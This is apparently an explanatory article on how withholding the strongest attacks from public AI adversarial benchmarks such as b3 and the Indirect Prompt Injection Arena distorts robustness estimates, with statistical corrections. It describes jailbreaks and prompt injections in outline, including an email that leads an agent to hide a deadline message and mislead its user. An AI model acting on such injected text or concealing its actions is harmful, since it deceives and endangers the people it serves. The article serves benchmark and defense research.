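# How Withholding the Strongest Attacks Distorts Robustness Estimates from Public Adversarial Benchmarks

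## What an adversarial benchmark measures and why some attacks are withheld

An adversarial benchmark is a standard test of how well an AI system holds up when people try to make it misbehave. Its makers collect attacks, usually short texts, run them against many systems under the same conditions and report how often they work. Developers use the results to choose a model or to check whether a new defense helps. Some makers publish only some of their attacks and withhold the ones that work best. A low success rate on the public attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the withheld ones would work on the same system.

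Benchmarks for systems built on language models (programs that respond to text with text, such as those behind chatbots) mostly cover two kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the user. For example, a chatbot refuses to tell someone how to get past a neighbour's burglar alarm, so they ask for a scene in a crime novel in which a burglar explains the job step by step. The jailbreak succeeds if the scene contains working instructions.

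In a *prompt injection* the user is the victim. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email, made to look like marketing, contains an instruction to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant complies, and the user sees nothing odd in the summary. Prompt injections matter most for *agents*, language models that can use tools to do things like read files, send mail and run code. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish prompt injections, which defeat the user's intent, from jailbreaks, which defeat the model designer's.

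### From attempts to an attack success rate

A trial starts with a goal, such as making the assistant hide the deadline email. The tester places one attack text where an attacker could have placed it, runs the model, and gives the output to a judge. The judge can be a person, a short program that checks which tools the agent used, or a second language model with written criteria. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts.

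Language models answer with some randomness, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next run, and careful testers repeat each one. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) introduces the b3 benchmark for the models inside agents. The benchmark runs every attack five times in each setting, scores each output from 0 to 1 for how close it came to the attacker's aim, and averages the scores. *Attack strength* is the probability that an attack succeeds against a given model, or its mean score on such a scale. It depends on both the attack and the model, so the same text may be strong against one model and useless against another.

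An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without knowing which attempts it counts. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded, about 3%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate over all attempts, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. The organisers then re-ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model, and the rates were 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were the same, but the competition rate included every attempt, even clumsy first tries, while the re-run used only attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model.

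Researchers who study jailbreaks often count goals instead of attempts, and treat a goal as reached if any of K tries succeeds. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of reaching the goal is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries, with no improvement in the attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the two counts separate names, an average over N attempts and a "top-N" rate, which is useful because people confuse them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had 392 tries per goal and its rival had one, so the reported rates of 89% and 31% measured different things.

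The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks that translate a harmful request into a language with little training data, over 150 combinations of request and model. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% as successes. A language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. Many of the supposed successes on one model were just the request translated back into English.

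### The average, the best on the list and the best that exists

Even once the attempts and the judge are settled, "how well do attacks work on this model?" can mean several things. Suppose a benchmark has three attacks that succeed against a model in 5%, 10% and 60% of attempts. If each attack is tried equally often, the ASR over the whole list is 25%. But an attacker who had the list would use the attack that works 60% of the time, and a better attack may exist that the benchmark's makers never found.

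Let $p(a)$ be the strength of attack $a$ against the model and $A$ the list of attacks. The average strength is $\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} p(a)$, and the maximum on the list is $\max_{a \in A} p(a)$. The maximum that exists is taken over every attack someone could find, most of which nobody has written down. We now remove the 60% attack from the list.

| Quantity | All three attacks | Without the 60% attack |
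|---|---|---|
| Average success of the list | 25% | 7.5% |
| Success of the best attack on the list | 60% | 10% |
| Success of the best attack that exists | 60% or more | 60% or more |

The average drops to less than a third of its old value, and the highest success rate on the list drops to a sixth. The bottom row doesn't change, because deleting an attack from the list doesn't alter the model. But the deletion reduces how much a reader can learn from the list. With all three attacks, the reader knows that the best attack succeeds at least 60% of the time; with two, the reader knows only that it succeeds at least 10% of the time, which is true but not much use in deciding whether to connect the model to a bank account. Retries widen the practical difference. If tries are independent, an attacker with the 60% attack has a better than 90% chance of success by the third try, while one with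 the 10% attack needs 22 tries to pass 90%.

Gaps of this size occur in real data. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 settings of one jailbreak method, which teaches the model a code and then makes the request in it, on 100 harmful requests. Against Mistral-7B, the average setting succeeded on 15.9% of the requests and the best on 81%. Repeating the deletion on their full grid of results, by removing the six strongest settings, lowers the average to 6.0% and the best to 28%.

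In the same experiment, each of the 100 requests succeeded under at least one of the 36 settings, so an attacker free to try them all would have succeeded more often than with the best single setting. Some of that gain may come from having 36 chances instead of one. Either way, the success rate of the best single attack on a list is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve by trying the whole list.

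### Why security depends on the strongest attack

Engineers assessing a system's security care about its *worst-case robustness*, which is how well it withstands the strongest attack an attacker could find within a stated budget and level of access. The definition includes budget and access because an attacker who can read a model's internal parameters has options that a person typing into a chat window lacks, and a week of computing time allows a longer search than an hour.

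Worst-case performance matters because attackers can discard what fails, keep and share what works, and often need to succeed only once. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) worried about even a low success rate in their competition because one successful exploit can compromise a whole system. When they ran a selection of the attacks on a range of models, one try per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten tries raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models.

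If the attempts in a benchmark resemble those a deployed system will meet, their average attack success rate is a fair estimate of how many will succeed against that system. A rate of 0.5% would mean about five in every thousand. Benchmarks are rarely this representative, because their makers chose the attacks for other reasons, such as variety or success in a contest.

Most benchmarks use a *static attack set*, a fixed list of attacks written before the tested defense existed or without regard to it. Such a list takes few resources to run and tests every system the same way, but a filter that blocked only the texts on the list would score an ASR of zero and stop no other attack. An *adaptive attacker* studies the defense and changes the attack in response. Nasr and colleagues argue that a worst-case evaluation should measure resistance to the "strongest possible attacker", one who adapts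 and has no artificial cap on computing budget. They borrow this standard from computer security, where analysts have long assumed that the adversary knows how the system works. Their adaptive attacks got past 12 published defenses, most of which had near-zero reported attack success rates on weaker tests.

Some would call that demanding standard unfair to defenses that only increase the computation an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues answer that a defense offers no real computational barrier if it can be broken with a day of computation on rented processors. The definition of worst-case robustness given above is a little less strict, since it lets a tester set a smaller budget and report robustness within it. The tester must still search for the strongest attack within that budget, and a static list of attacks does not do this. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an open competition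 that tried to build this search into the benchmark. Participants submitted 21 attacking programs and 20 defending ones.

### Two reasons for keeping attacks private

People who withhold the strongest attacks from a public benchmark usually cite both misuse and overfitting. Overfitting here means that a developer tunes a model to the particular items of a test, so that its score rises without any general gain in robustness. Bazinska and colleagues removed the most effective attacks from their public data to "further mitigate any misuse", and add that the removal makes it "harder for model providers to overfit to our benchmark". Zou and colleagues planned a private leaderboard "to prevent overfitting to known attacks and active misuse". *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) keeps its attack set secret "to reduce benchmark overfitting and limit the dissemination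 of operationally useful attack techniques".

The two reasons for withholding attacks, overfitting and misuse, support different policies. Overfitting is a reason to hide test items of any strength, since a developer can train on weak attacks as easily as on strong ones. Only the worry about misuse explains why a benchmark maker would withhold the strongest attacks in particular. Doing so protects those attacks from both dangers, but developers can still overfit to the weaker ones that are published.

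Some researchers publish their attacks rather than withhold them. The makers of JailbreakBench keep an open repository of jailbreak texts and the models' responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which describes the repository, acknowledges that fear of misuse has made researchers hesitant to share such texts, but argues that they can serve as a first training set for defenses. The organisers of *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest in prompt injection by email, released all 208,095 submissions. The case for openness is serious, because outsiders can check an open benchmark and defenders can learn from it. But Maple, Yucel and colleagues see training on open attacks as a problem, because developers can raise their scores this way without making their models more robust.

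### Three ways to release a benchmark without its strongest attacks

"The attacks are private" can describe three quite different arrangements, and only one of them changes what a public score measures.

Some makers publish only a weaker subset of their attacks. They use a *selection rule* to decide which attacks to release and which to withhold. The result is a *filtered set*, a published set of attacks that deliberately omits the strongest. The b3 benchmark's public data are a filtered set, and so are the 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues released from their competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Anyone can run a filtered set and get an ASR, but that ASR covers only the weaker attacks. In the invented example, it would be 7.5%, compared with 25% for the full list.

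Others keep a *private test set*. The attack texts stay secret, but the makers run every system on all of them and publish the scores, as the MLCommons benchmark does. The public score in the example would still be 25%, but outsiders couldn't inspect the attacks and would have to trust the makers or an auditor. A private test set can also still lack the strongest attack that exists. MLCommons implements only known jailbreak techniques, so a cleverer attacker could do better than anything in its set.

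A benchmark maker can also publish the test environment without the attack texts. Dziemian and colleagues released their full evaluation kit "except for attack strings", so testers get the scenarios and the means of judging but supply their own attacks. Without attacks, the kit yields no score that withholding could distort, and any ASR a tester reports covers attacks that the tester chose and can describe.

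One project may do more than one of these things, in which case readers can't tell what a score means from the benchmark's name alone. Bazinska and colleagues ranked 34 models using the strong attacks missing from their public data, so their ranking is not a filtered score, but a developer who runs the public attacks gets one. Dziemian and colleagues published both the 95 weak attacks and the empty test kit, and they offer to evaluate models on their full benchmark on request.

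## How two benchmarks removed their strongest attacks

The b3 benchmark and the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena both came from contests in which hundreds of people tried to trick AI agents. Both published filtered sets of attacks, but they used different rules to decide which attacks were too strong to publish. Those rules affect what anyone can learn by running the public attacks.

### How b3's makers found 210 strong attacks

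Lakera, a company that sells security software for AI systems, built b3 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Lakera already ran an online game called Gandalf, in which players try to talk a language model into breaking its rules. For b3 it made a new version with ten imaginary agents. One plans holidays, and the player tries to get a phishing link into the itinerary. Another helps lawyers with research, and the player tries to make it email protected witness details to an outsider.

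Bazinska and colleagues recruited 947 players for a closed trial and randomly assigned each player one of seven language models to attack throughout. After each attempt, the game showed the player a score out of 100. A score above 75 counted as a success and opened the next level. The players wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded.

One success in the game is weak evidence that an attack is strong, since the player may have faced an easy model or had a lucky run. So Bazinska and colleagues resubmitted every successful attack to all seven models and averaged each attack's scores over models and repetitions. These seven make up b3's *rating panel*, the models testers use to measure how strong an attack is. The panel included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and a Mistral model from early 2024.

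Each imaginary agent had three levels of defense. The lowest gave the agent only basic standing instructions from its developer. The middle level added explicit security instructions, and at the highest the model also judged its own output and could veto it. For every agent at every level, Bazinska and colleagues kept the seven attacks with the best average scores. If an attack ranked in the top seven at more than one level, they replaced the duplicate with the next-best attack. The resulting 210 attacks (7 attacks × 10 agents × 3 levels) were all different and made up about 0.1% of those the players wrote.

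The researchers ran each agent's 21 attacks at all three levels, five times each, for a total of 3,150 runs per model. A model's "vulnerability score" is the average over these runs, so lower is better. With reasoning switched on (the model works through a problem in writing before answering), Grok 4 scored 0.20, GPT-5 scored 0.28 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.59. Every score in the main ranking comes from the 210 strong attacks.

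Averaging over the panel favours attacks that work on many models. An attack that scored 1.0 on one panel model and 0 on the other six would average 0.14, so it would be unlikely to be among the 210. But that attack would matter most to someone deploying that one model. Even the full b3 set may therefore lack the worst attack that the players found against a particular model.

### Which attacks b3's makers published

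Bazinska and colleagues argue that their attacks are hard to misuse elsewhere because players wrote each one for a particular imaginary agent. As a further precaution, they published only the attacks they call "lower quality". The published attacks score 0.18 on average across models and defense levels, while the 210 withheld attacks average 0.56.

They say they removed the most effective attacks from the public set, but they don't give the cut-off. They do give one for a "low quality" set, described in an appendix that covers their test of whether different attacks would change the ranking of models. For that set, they dropped every attack that had scored above 0.75 on at least one model, then picked the best of the rest in the usual way.

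The public set is probably the appendix set. Lakera's page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, lists only one b3 dataset, which has 630 rows and a name ending in "weak". According to Inspect Evals' *b3*, the documentation for the public code, each attack appears in the data three times, once per defense level, so the dataset contains 210 attacks. That is exactly the number that the usual selection produces, but Bazinska and colleagues don't say that the two sets are the same.

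If they are the same, the rule has some odd effects. The filter looks at an attack's best result on the panel, whereas the ranking that produced the strong 210 looks at its average. Consider two invented attacks:

| | Best score on the panel | Average over seven models | Outcome under the 0.75 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 0.8 on one model and 0 on six | 0.8 | 0.11 | Removed |
| Scores 0.7 on all seven models | 0.7 | 0.7 | Eligible for publication |

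The attack in the lower row would be far more useful to someone who doesn't know which model a target runs, and its average is high enough that it might also belong among the strong 210. The published set averages 0.18, so it can't contain many attacks like it. A rule based on the best score and a rule based on the average can select different attacks, so users need to know which one the makers applied to understand what is missing.

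The rule would also favour attacks that had succeeded by luck. Every candidate had scored above 75 out of 100 in the game. To stay in the set, it then had to score no more than 0.75 on all seven models when Bazinska and colleagues tried it again, including the model that the player had beaten. Some scores may have dropped because the researchers adjusted the imaginary agents during the trial. Other attacks presumably worked once by chance. A set built this way contains few attacks that work reliably on any panel model, although a real attacker would keep the reliable ones.

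### What b3's users run and what they are told

A developer can run b3 on a new model by installing Inspect Evals, a free collection of benchmarks that runs on the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, and typing a single command. It isn't obvious which attacks that command loads. The documentation lists an optional setting for the attack file's location, with a default of "None", but doesn't name the file the code uses in that case. UK AISI's catalogue, *Evals*, lists b3 as having 630 samples. That matches the weak dataset, but the 210 strong attacks at three levels would also make 630.

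The program evidently fetches its data from Hugging Face, since its changelog records a December 2025 update to how it connects there. The only b3 dataset that Lakera lists on Hugging Face is the weak one, so a user who runs the program unchanged almost certainly runs the weak attacks.

A user who runs only the public attacks can't compare the result with the scores in the paper. A new model that scores 0.20 on these attacks is slightly more vulnerable than the average model that Bazinska and colleagues ran, which scored 0.18. In the published ranking, however, 0.20 would equal Grok 4's score and beat GPT-5's. Multiplying the new score by about three doesn't fix the comparison, because the ratio of 0.56 to 0.18 is an average over many attacks and models and may not hold for any one model. For a model that scored 0.40 on the public set, it would give a score of about 1.24 on a scale that ends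 at 1.

A fair comparison needs the same attacks on both models. The developer can run the public set on Grok 4 and the new model to see which does better, but the ranking might be different on the strong attacks.

Users may not learn about the filter if they start with the code instead of the paper or the dataset. Bazinska and colleagues disclose it in three places in their paper, and the dataset has the word "weak" in its name. But the developers of Inspect Evals tell users that "this code was directly used to obtain experimental results presented in the paper", and point those who want the "exact same results" to a script. No script can produce those results without the 210 withheld attacks, and the documentation has no warning about this.

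The user guide has the same gap. *How to Run the Backbone Breaker Benchmark (B3)* (Bazinska, 2026), published on Lakera's website in April 2026, gives step-by-step instructions. It describes what b3 loads as "curated adversarial attacks" distilled from about 200,000 human attempts, and its section "Reproducing the Paper's Results" provides a script with the paper's models and settings. The guide warns that a full run takes several hours and costs thousands of dollars, but it doesn't mention that the public attacks are weaker. A reader could therefore spend the money and get results that don't match the published ones without knowing why.

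Earlier announcements had not mentioned the filter either. In its launch post, Lakera described the best 0.1% of the attacks as "the final b3 benchmark" and promised to release the code once it had informed the companies whose models were affected. In the abstract on the UK AI Security Institute's website, Bazinska and colleagues announce the release of "our benchmark, dataset, and evaluation code". Someone who read only these announcements would not learn that the public dataset shares few attacks, if any, with the dataset used for the ranking.

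It would take one sentence in the documentation to put this right.

### How the Arena's organisers chose 2,679 attacks

Gray Swan AI, which runs public contests in attacking AI systems, held the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. In 18 of the contest's 41 scenarios, an AI agent used tools such as email or a shopping site. In 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots. The attacker controlled one piece of outside material that the agent read, such as a message, a file or a web page.

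Succeeding was harder than in b3. In most scenarios the agent had to carry out the harmful action and also give the user a final reply that didn't reveal it. An attack would fail if the agent deleted a file and then mentioned the deletion. Participants could try as often as they liked and ask for a verdict only when an attempt looked promising. They submitted 67,634 attempts for judging, about a quarter of the total.

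Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine of the 8,648 successes for each pairing of a model with a scenario, which gave them 2,679 attacks. Unlike b3's makers, they didn't first re-test the attacks to find the strongest, so one success was enough to qualify. The set therefore reflects how easy each model was to break. Successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 344 of the attacks and those against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier supplied 315, but only 44 came from successes against Claude Opus 4.5.

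### Why weak attacks are poor stand-ins for strong ones

Dziemian and colleagues then ran the 2,679 attacks on all 13 models from the contest and on two others to measure *transfer*, which is whether an attack works on a model other than the one it was made for. They left out the screenshot scenarios for models that can't read images. How often an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had originally worked on.

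| Model the attacks first beat | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | More than 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

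Attacks that had beaten Opus, the most robust model, worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen, one of the most vulnerable, worked on Opus 0% of the time, which, allowing for rounding, means at most one success in 276.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack which overcomes strong safety training exploits a basic weakness in how most language models follow instructions. Attacks on vulnerable models can rely on simpler tricks that better-trained models resist. One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording, which fits this account.

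Two other factors may have widened the gap. The organisers acknowledge that participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make transfer look easier. Opus's attacks also come from fewer scenarios than Qwen's. Participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 main-round scenarios, so its 44 attacks come from at most 17 scenarios, even if all four pilot scenarios are included. Qwen's 276 attacks come from at least 31, because each scenario could contribute no more than nine. The scenarios in which Opus failed were probably easier to attack than average, which would raise the success rate of its 44 attacks on other models.

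Easier scenarios can't explain Qwen's 0%, though. At least 24 of the Qwen attacks must come from scenarios in which someone broke Opus, and at most one of these attacks succeeded against Opus.

The transfer results make it implausible that a model's score on weak attacks could be scaled up to predict its score on strong ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that attacks and models are ranked on a single scale, and an attack beats every model ranked below it. A weak attack then fails on every model ranked above it, so its results don't show whether a model is slightly or far above it. If strong attacks work differently from weak ones, as Dziemian and colleagues suggest, weak attacks are even less informative.

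The attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time, almost the same as the 0% for Opus, so a tester with only those attacks would call both models very safe. But the attacks that had beaten Opus worked on Sonnet at least 44% of the time, which the tester would have had no reason to expect from the Qwen results.

A few strong attacks can also account for much of a robust model's measured risk. Opus's ASR of 2.5% over all 2,679 attacks means about 67 attacks succeeded. These include at least 22 of the 44 attacks that had already succeeded against Opus. Removing those 44 attacks, 1.6% of the set, would eliminate about a third or more of the successes and lower Opus's ASR to 1.7% or less.

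### The 95 attacks that the Arena's organisers published

Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen but hadn't worked on any closed model, meaning one whose developer doesn't publish its internal parameters. This rule excluded attacks too weak to beat Qwen and those strong enough to beat even one closed model. The contest included nine closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Amazon, and the transfer experiment added Gemini 3 Pro.

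The 95 attacks are about a third of the 276 Qwen attacks in the full set. They are weaker than the Qwen attacks as a whole, many of which did work on the more vulnerable closed models.

The selection rule determines in advance how the closed models in the experiment score on the public set. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ASR of 45% on the full set and Opus had 2.5%, but both have an ASR of 0% on the 95 public attacks because the organisers removed every attack that had worked on either model. If a company reported this 0% for its model, the figure would reflect the selection rule rather than the model's robustness.

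A tester who re-ran the 95 attacks on those models might still see a few succeed, because Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model and some may have failed by chance. An attack with a 30% chance of beating one closed model, and no chance against the rest, would have a 70% chance of getting through the filter. An attack with an independent 30% chance against each of ten closed models would get through only about 3% of the time. The filter is therefore much better at removing attacks that work broadly than those that sometimes work on a single model.

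The rule doesn't guarantee an ASR of zero for a model that wasn't in the experiment. A high ASR would be a serious warning, since attacks that failed on ten other models would be succeeding on this one. A low ASR is much less informative, because such attacks fail on fairly vulnerable models as well as robust ones.

The Arena's organisers were more open about their filter than b3's were. They state the rule in their paper's abstract, where anyone deciding whether to use the 95 attacks is likely to see it. They also published no ranking that a user might mistake for results on the public set. Their headline rates come from the contest, and their transfer rates come from all 2,679 attacks.

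### How long a strength rating lasts

Both filters depend on which models the makers tested. All seven models on b3's panel date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. An attack that was too strong to publish then may be harmless to a newer model, and a newer model may be vulnerable to an attack that the panel resisted.

An attack's success also depends on how the model is set up. Dziemian and colleagues switched off reasoning for most of the Arena's models and asked companies to turn off the extra filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs. In their transfer experiment, 35% of the attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it. The label "weak" therefore describes how an attack did against particular models, with particular settings, at a particular time. Dziemian and colleagues hope to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and current models,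 which would keep their ratings more current than b3's.

### What other benchmark makers do

The organisations that published only their weaker attacks have made different choices at other times. Gray Swan's earlier contest led to the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, for which Zou and colleagues planned a private leaderboard.

Lakera has shared far larger collections under the Gandalf name, including one with 423,000 rows, and none of them has "weak" in its title. Researchers also hold back more than attacks. Bazinska and colleagues used a language model to adapt b3's attacks to new agents, but published only an excerpt of the model's instructions. Dziemian and colleagues described their most widely effective templates only in outline. These omissions don't change any scores, but they make it harder for outsiders to rebuild the missing attacks and find out how much difference those attacks make.

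## How removing strong attacks changes average scores

People without access to the withheld attacks can often still estimate how far the published average is from the average over the full set. Statisticians have worked with incomplete data of this kind since at least 1760, when Daniel Bernoulli used records of smallpox survivors to estimate how much longer people would live if the disease disappeared. Applied to benchmarks, their methods show that withholding a small share of the attacks usually changes the average only a little, even when the withheld attacks are far stronger than any published ones.

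### Truncation and censoring

In 1897 Francis Galton analysed the speeds of American trotting horses. The register he used listed only horses that had pulled a loaded cart for a mile in 2 minutes 30 seconds or less. Nobody recorded the slower horses, so Galton didn't know their times or how many there were. *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to illustrate *truncation*, in which the data omit values beyond a cut-off and don't show how many were omitted. In *censoring*, the exact values beyond the cut-off are also missing, but the analyst knows the cut-off and how many values lie beyond it.

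That extra knowledge can greatly change an estimate. *A Weibull maximum likelihood estimation example*, from the US standards agency NIST, has data on 20 units that engineers tested for up to 500 hours. Ten failed, after 277 hours on average, and the other ten were still working at the end. An engineer who ignored the ten that kept working would put the average lifetime at 277 hours. NIST counts them as lasting more than 500 hours, assumes lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution (a common choice for products that wear out), and estimates an average of 541 hours.

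A filtered set of attacks is truncated if its makers publish the weak attacks but say nothing about the rest, and censored if they also disclose the cut-off and the number of attacks they withheld. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena is close to censored, since its organisers give their rule and the number of attacks they started with. The b3 benchmark is closer to truncated, because its makers give no cut-off for the public set and don't say how many attacks they removed.

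To estimate a full distribution from its visible part, statisticians write down a *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown parameters, and choose the parameter values that make it largest. Let $f(x)$ be the density of attack strength (roughly, how common attacks of strength $x$ are) and $F(c)$ the share of all attacks with strength below the cut-off $c$. For $n$ published attacks with strengths $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and no information about the rest, the likelihood is

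$$L_{\text{truncated}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(x_i)}{F(c)}.$$

Every published attack lies below $c$, so the analyst divides the density there by $F(c)$ to make it integrate to 1. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of the Mean of a Function* (2026) uses the same formula and gives Shakespeare's vocabulary as an example of the problem, because his works contain no record of the words he knew but never wrote.

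If the makers also report that they withheld $m$ attacks, the likelihood becomes

$$L_{\text{censored}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) \times \bigl(1-F(c)\bigr)^m.$$

Each withheld attack multiplies the likelihood by $1-F(c)$, the probability that an attack is stronger than the cut-off. *Maximum Likelihood with Censored Data* does the same for people who are still alive when a study stops observing them, because the analyst knows only that they lived at least that long.

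### A filter applied to 1,000 invented attacks

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 attacks whose strengths against one model follow a Beta(1,9) distribution, a standard curve for values between 0 and 1. The share of attacks stronger than $x$ is $(1-x)^9$, so most attacks are weak and a few are strong. If the makers withhold the strongest 5%, or 50 attacks, the cut-off strength $c$ satisfies $(1-c)^9 = 0.05$, which gives $c \approx 0.28$.

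| Quantity | All 1,000 attacks | The 950 published attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean strength | 0.100 | 0.087 |
| Median strength | 0.074 | 0.069 |
| Strength that one attack in a thousand exceeds | 0.54 | 0.28 |

The 50 withheld attacks have a mean strength of 0.355, about four times that of the published ones. Removing them lowers the mean by only 13% because they were a small part of the set, but the value in the bottom row falls by almost half. The filter therefore makes little difference to a developer who cares about the average attack, but it removes the attacks that an attacker would choose from.

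The change in the mean follows a simple formula. If the makers withhold a share $w$ of the attacks, then

$$\text{full mean} - \text{published mean} = \frac{w}{1-w}\,\bigl(\text{withheld mean} - \text{full mean}\bigr).$$

With $w = 0.05$, the difference is a nineteenth of 0.255, or about 0.013. In the earlier three-attack example, removing one attack withheld a third of the set, so the multiplier was a half and the average dropped much further.

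The threefold gap between b3's published and strong attacks is nearly as large as the one in this example. To work out how much the filter changed the average, a reader would also need to know what share of the attacks the makers withheld, and from what pool.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many claims about which system is safer are based on attack success rates that aren't comparable. Comparing one model's public score with another's full score has this problem. In this example, the comparison would show a 13% improvement that came entirely from the filter.

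### What the number of withheld attacks adds

A reader who knows the shape of the distribution can correct for the filter. Suppose the reader knows that strengths follow a Beta(1, β) distribution but not that β is 9. The distribution's mean is $1/(1+\beta)$, so finding β gives the full average.

The arithmetic is easier after a change of scale. If $x$ follows a Beta(1, β) distribution, then $t = -\ln(1-x)$ follows an exponential distribution with rate β, the curve that describes waiting times between random events. The cut-off of 0.283 becomes $\tau = 0.333$ on the new scale. Below that cut-off, the average of $t$ is

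$$\frac{1}{\beta} - \frac{\tau e^{-\beta\tau}}{1-e^{-\beta\tau}},$$

a special case of a formula that *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* (2026) derives. For the 950 published attacks this average is about 0.0936. A reader who forgot about the filter would take β to be 1/0.0936, or 10.7, and put the mean strength at 0.086. Solving the equation properly gives a β of 9 and a mean of 0.100.

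If the makers also say that they withheld 50 attacks, the estimate becomes simpler. It is the number of published attacks divided by the sum of all the $t$ values, with τ standing in for each withheld one:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{n}{\sum t_i + m\tau} = \frac{950}{88.9 + 16.6} \approx 9.0.$$

Both methods are right on average, but the second is more precise. Statisticians measure this precision with *Fisher information*. In a large sample, the variance of the best estimate is about one divided by the information. The two cases compare as follows:

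$$I_{\text{truncated}} = n\left[\frac{1}{\beta^2} - \frac{\tau^2 e^{\beta\tau}}{(e^{\beta\tau}-1)^2}\right] \approx \frac{478}{\beta^2}, \qquad I_{\text{censored}} = \frac{n}{\beta^2} = \frac{950}{\beta^2}.$$

Knowing the number of withheld attacks therefore increases the information about β by a factor of 1.99. The standard error of β falls from 0.41 to 0.29, which agrees with Germán Rodríguez's variance formula for censored exponential data. With all 1,000 strengths, it would be 0.28. Publishing the number of withheld attacks thus recovers almost all the information about β that the filter removed, as long as the assumed distribution is right.

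Most of this gain comes from the number of withheld attacks rather than the cut-off. If the makers filter on strength and publish each attack's strength, a reader can infer the cut-off from the largest published value, which is typically within 0.002 of it in this example. The reader can't infer the number withheld as directly from the published data.

The more attacks a benchmark's makers withhold, the more it helps users to know how many they withheld. Below a low cut-off, attack strengths have much the same distribution whatever β is, so the published strengths alone provide little information about β. Publishing the number of withheld attacks would multiply that information by about 26 if the makers withheld half of the attacks, and by more than 1,000 if they withheld 90%.

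### Bounds that assume no distribution

The corrections above assume that the Beta curve continues past the cut-off. If each of the 50 withheld attacks instead had a strength of 0.9, the 950 published attacks, the cut-off and the number withheld would all stay the same. A reader who assumed the Beta curve would still estimate a full mean of 0.100, but the true figure would be 0.127.

It is possible to make a weaker claim without assuming any curve. Each withheld attack must have a strength between the cut-off and 1. If $\bar{x}$ is the published mean and $w$ the share withheld, then

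$$(1-w)\bar{x} + wc \;\le\; \text{full mean} \;\le\; (1-w)\bar{x} + w.$$

In the example, the published attacks contribute 0.082 to the full mean. The withheld attacks add at least 0.014, if they all have success rates exactly at the cut-off, and at most 0.05, if they all always succeed. The full mean therefore lies between 0.096 and 0.132.

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for surveys and experiments with missing outcomes. David Lee (2009) used a related method to study how a US job-training programme affected wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs.

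These bounds also show how much each disclosure is worth:

| What the reader knows besides the published scores | Mean of the full set | Strongest attack in the full set |
|---|---|---|
| The withheld attacks are stronger than 0.28, but not how many there are | Just above 0.087 to just below 1 | 0.28 to 1 |
| There are 50 withheld attacks, but not that they are stronger | 0.082 to 0.132 | 0.28 to 1 |
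| There are 50 withheld attacks, all stronger than 0.28 | 0.096 to 0.132 | 0.28 to 1 |

If readers don't know how many attacks were withheld, they can say almost nothing about the full mean, because a huge number of near-perfect attacks could be missing. Knowing the number narrows the mean to a fairly small range. The right-hand column never changes. One withheld attack that always succeeds would move the full mean by less than 0.001, even though it would defeat anyone who faced it. To say more about the strongest attack, readers have to extrapolate from the published scores, which requires further assumptions.

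If the benchmark's makers publish the mean strength of the withheld attacks against a model, readers can calculate that model's exact mean over all attacks instead of only bounding it. A developer can't do this for a new model until someone runs the withheld attacks on it.

### When other models decide which attacks are strong

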